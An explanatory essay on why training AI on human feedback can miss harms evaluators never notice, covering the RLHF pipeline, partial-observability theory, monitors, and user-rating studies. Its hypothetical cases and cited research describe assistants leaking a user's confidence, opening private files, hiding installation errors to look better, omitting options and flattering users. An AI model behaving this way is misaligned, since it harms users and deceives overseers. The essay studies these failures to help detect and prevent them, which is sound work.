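# Unnoticed harms as a blind spot for training AI on human feedback

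## How training on human feedback works and which harms go unnoticed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model to produce more of what people rated or chose as better. Together with other methods, it turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and runs errands. The people who give the feedback can judge only what they see or feel, and an assistant can do things to them that they don't notice. It may look through private files that the task doesn't require, share something told in confidence with the wrong person, or leave a good job listing out of a search. Whether a system trained on approval can learn to avoid such things is partly a question about how learning works and partly about whether an unnoticed act can harm or wrong anyone.

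### The training loop

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it reliably useful. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which includes RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers train a model to follow users' instructions, collect people's preferences and train a second model to predict them, and then optimize the first model against the second.

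Take a user who wants a reply to a recruiter. The model writes two versions, one brisk and one friendly. An evaluator (whoever supplies the feedback) reads both and picks the friendly one. Once they have many such choices, developers use them to train a preference model, also known as a reward model, which gives any output a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has the standard formula linking scores to choices:

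P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The left side is the predicted chance that people prefer y₁. If both outputs score the same, that chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if y₁ scores one point higher, and to about 88% if y₁ scores two points higher. Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the choices people made.

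From then on, the preference model stands in for the evaluators. The assistant writes new answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them without anyone having to read them, and an optimization algorithm shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. The score reflects the prompt, the output and the evaluators' judgments of the two. If the assistant opened a file while producing an answer and no evaluator saw this happen, the evaluators' choices contain no direct sign of it. Theorems on partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused, make this limit precise.

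A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer instead of comparing two. Developers can train a model to predict this rating and use the prediction as one more score. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a flawed ChatGPT update, explains how such scores combine. OpenAI rates each response using several reward signals, which cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's written specification, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

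Developers can also split the score by subject. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), one preference model scores helpfulness and learns from annotators' comparisons of ordinary conversations. A separate model scores safety and learns from adversarial prompts and harmful completions, which expert annotators checked for violations. This is a sensible way to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it is much less relevant to harms that occur during an ordinary task, such as when an assistant reads a folder it didn't need to open.

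### Who supplies the feedback

A user, a paid rater and an AI grader can notice different things. The user knows her own life and lives with the results, but she rates in passing, and a developer cannot easily tell what she meant. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback on AI features and found feedback tools that were hard to find and unclearly worded. They also cite earlier research on the weakness of yes-or-no votes, which hide what the rater was reacting to. A thumbs-up under an email, for example, might be for the tone, the speed or the spelling.

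Paid raters have instructions and time set aside for the work, but they read a stranger's exchange and usually never hear how things turned out. AI graders are models that score other models' outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. They can read far more than any person could, but they read only what a developer passes to them, and the rubric contains only what somebody thought to put in it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Meta, identifies poor coverage as a common fault of existing rubrics. To address this, the Meta team repeatedly split broad criteria into finer ones and filtered out the bad ones, which raised AI graders' accuracy by as much as 17.7 percentage points on JudgeBench, a test for such graders.

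For some tasks, developers train AI without relying on human opinions. Bengio and colleagues describe training on verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming because problems in those fields have correct answers. These rewards can also miss harms. When an assistant schedules a meeting, a program that checks whether the meeting is in the calendar doesn't record which folders the assistant opened along the way, unless somebody writes that check too.

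The public has only partial information about how much each of these sources contributes to the leading models, and most of it comes from the companies. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish summaries of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. The company may also train on chats and coding sessions if the user presses a feedback button or otherwise gives permission, and on data from its own employees' use of internal models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, paid workers from outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic also uses AI graders. Azar's short Bloomberg report, *Anthropic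 Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), states that the company uses its constitution, a statement of the values it wants in Claude, directly in training, including to rank responses.

OpenAI discloses a similar mixture. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company may train on ChatGPT conversations and sessions in its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and has vendors and experienced professionals create more data. The summary does not mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear whether they still serve as a reward. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources, along with synthetic data.

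Google states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it used human-preference data in post-training and trains on chats from its Gemini apps. Google is more specific than the others about what its reviewers do. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), they read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

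None of the three companies says in its EU summary how it weights one kind of feedback against another. The Dublin research group AIAL, which grades these summaries, had found 80 of them and graded 64. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the summary for Claude Opus 5 got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra's got a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got a C+ and a C. The group found no summary for another 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, need one. So the public evidence doesn't support a confident claim that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or AI graders, mostly determine how a current assistant behaves.

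### Harm, wrong and contextual integrity

A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong violates what someone is owed. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off, but nobody has wronged her. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) uses an example from trust law to show a wrong without a harm. A trustee puts the trust's money into a venture from which she personally profits. The venture does well and the beneficiaries gain, but the trustee has still breached her duty because she decided under a conflict of interest. Lange argues that the companies behind AI assistants plausibly owe their regular users duties of this kind, and can therefore fail a user who has lost nothing.

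A harmless wrong is an act that violates someone's rights but leaves them no worse off in any way they could find. Philosophers dispute whether such wrongs exist and how much they matter. Here, "unnoticed harm" means any setback or wrong that the affected person does not detect, or does not trace to its cause, at the time of the feedback.

Many of the examples involve private information, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity is useful for these. It holds that information is misused when it flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If a patient tells her doctor about an illness, the doctor may tell a specialist but not her employer, even though the information is the same. Whether sharing is acceptable depends on who passes what to whom, about whom, and on what terms, not on how secret the information is or how much damage it does.

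### One assistant, three cases

Suppose a woman looking for work gives an AI assistant access to her email, stored files and job site account. The assistant answers messages for her and shows her a shortlist of vacancies every morning, and she can give anything it does a thumbs up or thumbs down.

**Case A.** A user asks an assistant when her train leaves on Thursday. The assistant finds the ticket in her inbox, but while searching it also opens a folder of letters from her therapist, which it did not need. It gives her the right time, and she presses thumbs-up. Nobody else sees the letters, and they affect nothing the assistant does afterwards.

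**Case B.** A woman tells her AI assistant in confidence that she left her last job after a breakdown. Some weeks later, a hiring manager writes to arrange an interview with her. The assistant sends a warm reply that briefly mentions she has recovered from the breakdown. She skims the reply, likes the tone and presses thumbs-up. The manager has second thoughts and gives the interview to someone else, but tells her only that the schedule has changed, so she never learns the real reason.

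In Case C, a vacancy comes up that would suit her in pay, distance and kind of work, but the assistant leaves it off the shortlist. The ten jobs it does show her are decent, so she rates the list well. She doesn't apply for the missing job because she doesn't know about it.

By the standard of contextual integrity, case B is easy to judge as wrong, since confidential information about her health went to a possible employer. Case A is harder because she gave the assistant access to the folder, presumably for tasks that would need it, and no human read any of it. In case C, no information about her went anywhere, so whatever is wrong there must be something other than how her information was shared.

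### Six kinds of unnoticed harm

The harm in Case A is never felt. Opening the folder changed nothing in the woman's life, so she couldn't discover it from its effects. Only a record of what the assistant read could reveal it, and the feedback record may not include that. When a user of Claude rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its privacy help page, but not the raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it was copied into the chat. This rule protects her letters from the company's staff, but it also means that someone reading the feedback later might see only a correct train time. By contrast, if a user who has turned off the saving of activity sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats and any content in them, including data from connected apps. A reviewer might then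 see more of what the assistant drew on, but might also see her private papers.

In case B the woman does feel the loss, but she does not trace it to the system. She may blame the job market or her own CV. She gave her thumbs-up before the bad news came, and she has no reason to go back and change it.

Other harms appear only after the user has given feedback. An assistant that praises every draft of a user's cover letter will please her each time, but after six months she may write no better than before. In a statement reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed its failed update on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Lange describes more serious cases, such as a vulnerable user whose distorted beliefs an agreeable system confirms week after week. A user who reads her own conversations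 one at a time has little chance of spotting a change that takes months, but the company has the data that would show it.

Some harms are visible only across many people. Suppose a job-search assistant shows senior positions slightly less often to women over fifty. Each woman gets a plausible list and has no one else's to compare it with. Pooling a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would not necessarily reveal the pattern, because each person rates only their own list. Frik and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT's feedback form, which found that the design encouraged quick ratings of performance and actively discouraged the kind of discussion that might lead users to compare responses.

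A harm may also fall on someone who gives no feedback. Google acknowledges that to summarize an email from a named contact, it must process personal data about other people, and those people have no way to rate the summary. Neither does a recruiter misled by an application that an assistant embellished. Such people may not know that an assistant was involved. Even if they find out and complain, their complaint has no obvious route into the training data.

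Case C is an example of options never offered. Unlike in case A, the woman's life may be a good deal worse for it, and unlike in case B, no event, such as a cancelled interview, prompts her to wonder. A paid rater who saw only the shortlist would do little better, because they would have to know that the missing job existed to mark the shortlist down for omitting it.

These kinds of harm overlap. If the assistant in case C leaves out the job because of the woman's age, and does the same to others, the harm is both an option she was never offered and a pattern visible only across many people. If the secret in case B had been her sister's, part of the harm would have fallen on the sister, who gives no feedback.

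### Four views

People who have thought about this problem hold four different views. Some think feedback cannot teach a system to avoid harms its evaluators cannot see, however much feedback developers collect. Others think an act that nobody notices does no harm, so there is nothing to teach. A third, more hopeful group thinks that good conduct learned from visible cases extends to hidden ones. A fourth thinks someone other than the user must check for harms the user would miss.

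## The case that feedback cannot teach what the evaluator cannot see

The view that feedback cannot teach a system to avoid harms its evaluators don't see has a mathematical version. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) kept the logistic formula that earlier theory used for people's choices, but worked out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did. Earlier theory had assumed that she sees all of it, in which case the method is sound in principle. If people choose between outcomes with the probabilities in the formula, enough comparisons reveal how much better they consider one course of events than another, which is all a system needs to work out the best way to behave.

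### What training maximizes

In the model, a history is the full sequence of situations that an AI system passes through during a task. In case A, the history includes the search of the inbox, the opened folder of letters and the answer about the train. Each history h has a true return G(h), the value the evaluator would put on it if she knew everything in it. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its true score J(π) is the average true return of the histories it produces.

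The evaluator sees only an observation O(h), such as a log, a finished email or a train time. From this she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind what she sees. She then values the observation at the average return of those histories, weighted by her belief. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) · G(h′), summed over all histories h′

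In other words, G_obs(h) is how good h looks to her. Two histories that produce the same observation have the same G_obs, however much they differ in G. If developers fit a preference model to her choices in the ordinary way, which assumes she saw everything, the model learns G_obs. Optimization then favors the policy π with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs(π). More ratings make the estimate of G_obs more accurate, but they don't bring G_obs any closer to G. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the assistant on people's choices without a separate preference model.

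None of this requires a careless evaluator. She may hold sensible beliefs and report her preferences faithfully, and training will still aim at J_obs.

The model assumes that she has preferences about everything that happened, including the parts she never experiences. If the woman in case A wouldn't care that the assistant opened her therapist's letters, then G is the same with or without the intrusion, and there is nothing that feedback failed to teach. We can't determine mathematically whether she should care.

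### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A history can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define a history's overestimation error as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error as the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. Each is zero otherwise. Averaging each error over the histories that a policy produces gives the policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors.

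A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if it looks better to the evaluator (a higher J_obs) and the evaluator overrates it by more (a higher average overestimation error). "Deceptive" means only that a false belief held by the evaluator accompanies a better score, and it implies nothing about intentions.

A policy shows *overjustification*, compared with another, if its average underestimation error is lower but its true score J is also lower. The system gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much performance to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it reporting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The advisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

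Their central theorem connects these definitions to training. It assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

The proof uses the fact that, for any history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's histories, this difference equals J_obs − J. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

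Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's errors favor it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true values. That advantage can come from overrating the worse policy or underrating the best one.

The theorem applies only when the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and it doesn't establish how often that happens. Lang and colleagues also give examples in which the best policy looks better than it is, so an overrated assistant does not by itself show that training went wrong.

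### An installation that fails silently

Their main example is a deliberately simple one in which an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with any errors logged, or install CUDA with error messages discarded. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the errors.

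The drivers are worth 1 to her and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time, and when she sees a silent log, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the agent hid a failure. If the agent records errors, the result is worth 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. She sees everything, so it also looks worth 3.5 to her. If the agent discards errors, the result is worth 11 or −5, an average of 3. But when the installation fails, she sees a silent log, which she values at −2, halfway between 1 for an agent that never tried and −5 for one that hid a failure. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 4.5 on average, so training favors it.

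More suspicion would help. Her feedback favors honest logging only if she thinks the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), where r is how much worse a hidden failure is than a logged one. That threshold is about 83% when r is 1 and 20% when r is 20.

But an evaluator's suspicion can also teach the wrong behavior. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, because attempting CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 on average. Stopping leaves a silent log, however, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Her feedback therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. At these odds, ordinary training never teaches the agent to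 stop, whatever her level of suspicion, because throwing errors away always looks better than stopping.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward model to the evaluator's choices, computed the best policy under it, and repeated this for different penalties and levels of suspicion. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

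A companion example concerns NumPy, another package, whose normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. The agent can produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. The results matched the theory except in four settings, where the agent used the long log although the theory predicted that it would skip the installation. The simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these runs check the mathematics. Learning how real people rate such work requires experiments with people.

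### Case B in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to the leaked confidence. Suppose a plain reply to the hiring manager is worth 1 to the woman, and a warm reply is worth 1.2, minus 4 if it reveals her breakdown. This assistant can be warm only by mentioning her recovery, which reveals the breakdown. She skims the reply and notices the tone but not the leak. If she thinks a warm reply has a 2% chance of giving something away, she values it at 1.2 − 0.02 × 4 = 1.12 and prefers it to the plain reply, but its true value is 1.2 − 4 = −2.8.

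This is deceptive inflation. She overrates the warm reply by 3.92 and doesn't overrate the plain one. By the logistic formula, she would pick the warm reply about 53% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if she saw the leak. This slight preference is enough to give the warm reply the higher score, so further optimization will push the assistant toward it.

The incentive reverses only if her suspicion exceeds 5%, because 1.2 − 0.05 × 4 equals exactly 1. A more serious harm requires less suspicion. If the harm from the leak were 40 instead of 4, a suspicion of just over 0.5% would be enough, and her 2% would already protect her. But the harm is multiplied by her suspicion, which is zero if it never occurs to her that an assistant might mention her health to an employer. Even an enormous harm then has no effect on her feedback.

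The result also depends on the assumption that warmth requires a leak. If the assistant could write an equally warm reply without one, both warm replies would look worth 1.12 to her, and which one it learned to write would depend on something other than her feedback. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the truly best reply is among those that look best.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

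Part of the problem so far is that ordinary training wrongly treats approval of a warm reply as approval of everything in it. Lang and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if developers knew exactly what the evaluator can see and what she believes when she sees it.

Even then, unlimited comparisons may not reveal her values. They determine her true return only up to a harmless constant and what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, the set of changes to her values that would leave all her choices the same. In their notation, this set is ker B ∩ im Γ. A change belongs to ker B if it averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. It belongs to im Γ if it comes from changing the values of individual situations and adding up those changes over each history.

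In Case A, the assistant may have gone straight to the ticket or may have opened the letters too, and both histories end in the same correct answer. When two histories look identical to the evaluator, her feedback can reveal only their average value, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks the direct search is 90% likely and values it at 1, and thinks the intrusive search is 10% likely and values it at −1. A correct answer then looks worth 0.8 to her. It would also look worth 0.8 to someone who values both searches at 0.8 and doesn't mind the intrusion, or to someone who values the direct search at 0.7 and the intrusive one at 1.7, and so would like the assistant to read her letters. Further ratings of train times could never show which of these three sets of values the evaluator holds.

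A learner that picks the wrong set of values from those that fit the feedback can choose a bad action. In one example from Lang and colleagues, two of three actions look the same, and the feedback always fits some set of values that ranks one of the lookalikes highest, even if it is truly the worst of the three. In another, ordinary training finds the best action, while a learner given the evaluator's beliefs might settle on values that fit her feedback but lead to a worse action. Besides the evaluator's beliefs, the learner therefore needs a good way to choose among the values that fit, or a cautious way to act when it can't. Lang and colleagues leave this to future research.

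Sometimes the ambiguity disappears even though the evaluator never sees the hidden event. In one of their examples, two hidden events look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose that opening the letters usually slows the assistant down. The woman thinks there is a 5% chance that it opened them when an answer comes quickly and a 50% chance when it comes slowly. If she doesn't mind the wait itself, a quick answer looks worth 0.9 to her and a slow one 0. A learner that is given her beliefs can attribute this gap of 0.9 to the 45-percentage-point difference in how likely she thinks an intrusion is. It can then calculate that an intrusion lowers an answer's value to her by 0.9 / 0.45 = 2, which is correct. This works only because her suspicion varied and the learner had information about how much.

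Lang and colleagues tried this kind of inference on four versions of their software examples in which ordinary training chose the wrong action. A learner chose the best action in three of the four when it knew what the simulated evaluator could see and believed.

| Task and the evaluator's belief | Ordinary training | Learner that knew her beliefs | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time; silence means a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
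| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten; silence means a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | Install, log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time; silence means success with probability 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time; silence means success with probability 0.1 | Install, long log | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |

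The theory predicts the failure in the first row. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback cannot determine a separate value for each case. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Only the NumPy results, which involve no ambiguity, show the method working as intended.

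They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. That is encouraging, since nobody will ever know those beliefs exactly. But somebody still has to describe them approximately, and evaluators' beliefs differ from person to person.

### How much depends on an idealized evaluator

The evaluator in this model calculates expected values over complete histories and chooses according to an exact formula, so she is not much like a person. The model also leaves out an assistant's ability to influence her beliefs by reporting on its own work. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator is unrealistic, but they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad with real people. That is a reasonable guess, though they don't prove it.

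One of their examples doesn't depend on how she chooses, and it can be adapted to case A. Say the assistant can search in two ways. A thorough search opens every folder, including the therapist's letters, and always finds the train time. A restrained search stays out of private folders but misses the ticket one time in fifty. The woman would much rather have the restrained search, despite its occasional failures. But correct answers from the two searches look the same, so she must rate them alike. If she rates correct answers above failures, training favors the thorough search because it fails less often. If she rated failures higher, training would favor an assistant that fails on purpose. So no way of rating the answers would train the assistant to prefer the restrained search.

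This version of case A is worse for her than the original, where the intrusion achieved nothing and feedback neither rewarded nor penalized it. Here the intrusion makes the assistant slightly more reliable, so her honest approval of correct answers rewards the intrusion.

At the other extreme, an evaluator who knew the policy exactly would not be misled. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if she also understands the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities. In case B she would know that this assistant is warm only when it leaks, so she would value a warm reply at −2.8 even if she missed the sentence about her breakdown. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Someone who knew this much about an assistant would also hardly need to see its work to rate it.

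Real users fall somewhere in between, and their beliefs can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behavior they preferred. The paper focuses on people who overestimate the agent and so may choose a route that would be best for a flawless agent but could be disastrous for the one that training produces. For unnoticed harms, the finding suggests that a user's suspicion depends partly on what she has heard. News reports about assistants leaking data might raise it above 5% in case B, and a reassuring privacy notice might lower it again. A developer who measured her beliefs once could not assume that they would stay the same.

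### Beliefs about features

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of opened files. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, which are general properties such as "warm" or "reveals something private". Each feature f has a value R(f) to the evaluator. The true return of a history, and the rating she gives to what she observes, are then two sums:

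G(h) = Σ λ(h, f) · R(f)

rating(o) = Σ ε(o, f) · R(f)

Here λ(h, f) is how strongly feature f is really present in history h, and ε(o, f) is how strongly she believes it is present when she observes o. The values R(f) are the same in both sums, so a learner given her beliefs can infer them from her ratings and apply them to what really happened.

The ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes she has seen. Roughly, every feature that matters must appear in her beliefs about some observation, and it must not always be tied to the same other features.

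Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who rates four blocks of computer code. One valid block contains a security vulnerability that the person misses, and the other blocks have none. The person's ratings then contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and are even consistent with liking them. Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, equally valid, with a vulnerability that the person does notice. The difference between the ratings of the two blocks with vulnerabilities shows how bad the person considers a vulnerability to be. The learner can then correctly value the block with the missed vulnerability, even though the person's rating of it is still mistaken.

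The same could happen in case B. Suppose the woman once noticed a leak in a plain reply and rated that reply −3. She rates a plain reply without a leak 1, so the leak lowered her rating by 4 points. The learner can then conclude that the warm reply is worth −2.8, although she put it at 1.12.

This is a real answer to the claim that feedback can teach nothing about unnoticed harms, since a user only has to notice a leak sometimes. But the learner must find out from something other than her rating that the warm reply contained a leak and that she missed it. In case A, it might learn this from a record of opened files. In case C, it would have to know about a vacancy that appears nowhere in the shortlist. And if no evaluator ever recognizes some kind of harm, the learner can't tell from their ratings how heavily to penalize it.

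Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's features and beliefs exactly. They prove that a substitute model will do if it can express every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and if it has no ambiguity of its own. A very flexible substitute is more likely to express all those combinations, but its ambiguity is at least as large as the correct model's. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. Their paper is theoretical, and they haven't tested this proposal.

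### Correct feedback, thin coverage and a second reader

Training only on cases that evaluators can judge correctly does not guarantee an honest system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows this for systems that answer questions about facts hidden from the people asking. One system might report what it believes, while another reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator is right about every training case, the two give identical answers in training, so a method that judges systems only by their behavior cannot be certain to produce the honest one. The problem is worse if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, because every system that scores as well as possible will reproduce them.

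The result about correct feedback only rules out certainty. It doesn't show that the dishonest system is more likely. Lang and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. They say that no algorithm can find the right values among those that fit the feedback without further assumptions or built-in tendencies, but a real language model has many such tendencies. Much therefore depends on whether good conduct learned from visible cases extends to hidden ones.

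*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can't measure all of them equally well. The paper makes five assumptions, including that good work has many dimensions, that evaluation is finite and that the agent has limited resources. From these it proves that an optimized agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover, whichever training method developers use.

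This fits case C well. Searching another job site takes time and computing power, and the user rates only the ten vacancies in front of her, so the extra search would do little to raise the assistant's rating. It fits case A less well, since leaving a folder closed takes no effort, although working out which folders are needed does. The paper also proves that coverage falls toward zero as agents gain tools, because the ways tools can interact multiply much faster than the cost of evaluation grows. How quickly that would happen in practice depends on how many of those interactions matter to users, which the proof does not establish.

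Li and colleagues object that belief modeling requires someone to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which isn't feasible for open-ended work. They instead train a second model, called a monitor, that reads the full record of what the agent did and writes a criticism. A fixed verifier checks the criticism against the record. If the evidence supports it, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses reward. The monitor keeps learning along with the agent, so it can adapt to new kinds of deception. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, in any stable outcome the monitor exposes all deception and the agent doesn't deceive. An imperfect verifier is good enough if its errors are small and the penalty still outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving.

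In tests on small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. On an online shopping test, it raised the rate of success without deception by 39.8%.

In case B, a monitor that read the whole email would find the sentence about the breakdown. The warm reply looks only 0.12 better than the plain one, so even a modest penalty would reverse the incentive. But the improvement would come from the monitor, because the woman's rating would not change. In case C, the monitor might do no better than the woman, because a record of the assistant's actions need not mention a vacancy it never looked up.

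## What people approve of without noticing the harm

The theory predicts that people will approve of outputs whose harm they don't notice, and that training on their approval will produce more of those outputs. There is fairly strong evidence, from real users and paid participants, that people approve of harmful outputs. The evidence that training on this approval produces more of them comes mostly from small models, sometimes with simulated users, and from one failed update to ChatGPT.

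### Thumbs-up for misleading conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the AI assistant Claude might weaken a user's control over her own life, a risk they call disempowerment potential. They looked for three kinds. The assistant might distort her beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is watching her. She might hand over her moral judgments, for example by asking whether her partner is abusive and accepting its answer. Or she might let the assistant act for her in personal matters, for example by sending an ex the exact message it wrote.

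To find out how common this is, the study used Claude models to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test against human graders, Opus came within one grade of the human more than 95% of the time, though that is an easy standard to meet with only four grades.

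Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and did the same for values and for actions.

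Because a conversation that could mislead someone may not have done so, the researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong. In some conversations, a user had adopted a false belief and perhaps acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. Approval of these conversations was still above average. In others, users expressed regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average when there were signs like this that users' actions or moral judgments had gone wrong.

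People who penalize only the harms they notice would produce this pattern, but it also comes partly from the method. The graders often recognized a distorted action by the user's regret, so the users they identified include many who had noticed the harm. Someone who sent a similar message and lost a friend, but never connected the two, would probably not be among them, and her thumbs-up would look like any other.

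The ratings have other limits. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, not any particular claim in it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they checked, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software. They also point out that some people may really want to defer to an assistant, in which case a thumbs-up for a direct verdict isn't a mistake.

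The most common subject of the possible false beliefs was what someone else thinks or feels. Claude sometimes labeled partners and relatives as narcissistic or abusive after hearing only one side of a story. If the label is wrong, part of the harm falls on someone who never sees the conversation and so cannot rate it.

### What a preference model does with this approval

These results would be alarming if developers trained assistants only on thumbs-up ratings. Developers use other signals too, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favors disempowering answers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. A standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, then scored the answers.

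The researchers use best-of-N sampling. They take N answers, keep the one the preference model scores highest, and see how the kept answers change as N grows. A larger N means stronger selection for whatever the preference model scores highly. Suppose 30% of the answers to some prompt are disempowering. When N is 32, a preference model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment will still select a disempowering answer about 30% of the time. A model that always scores disempowering answers higher will select one almost every time, because the chance that none of the 32 answers is disempowering is about one in 90,000.

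The standard preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Using it to choose the best of 32 answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This is some reason for less alarm, because it shows that users' approval does not carry over directly into the score that shapes an assistant. Something in the preference model's training either offset users' attraction to such answers or never captured it.

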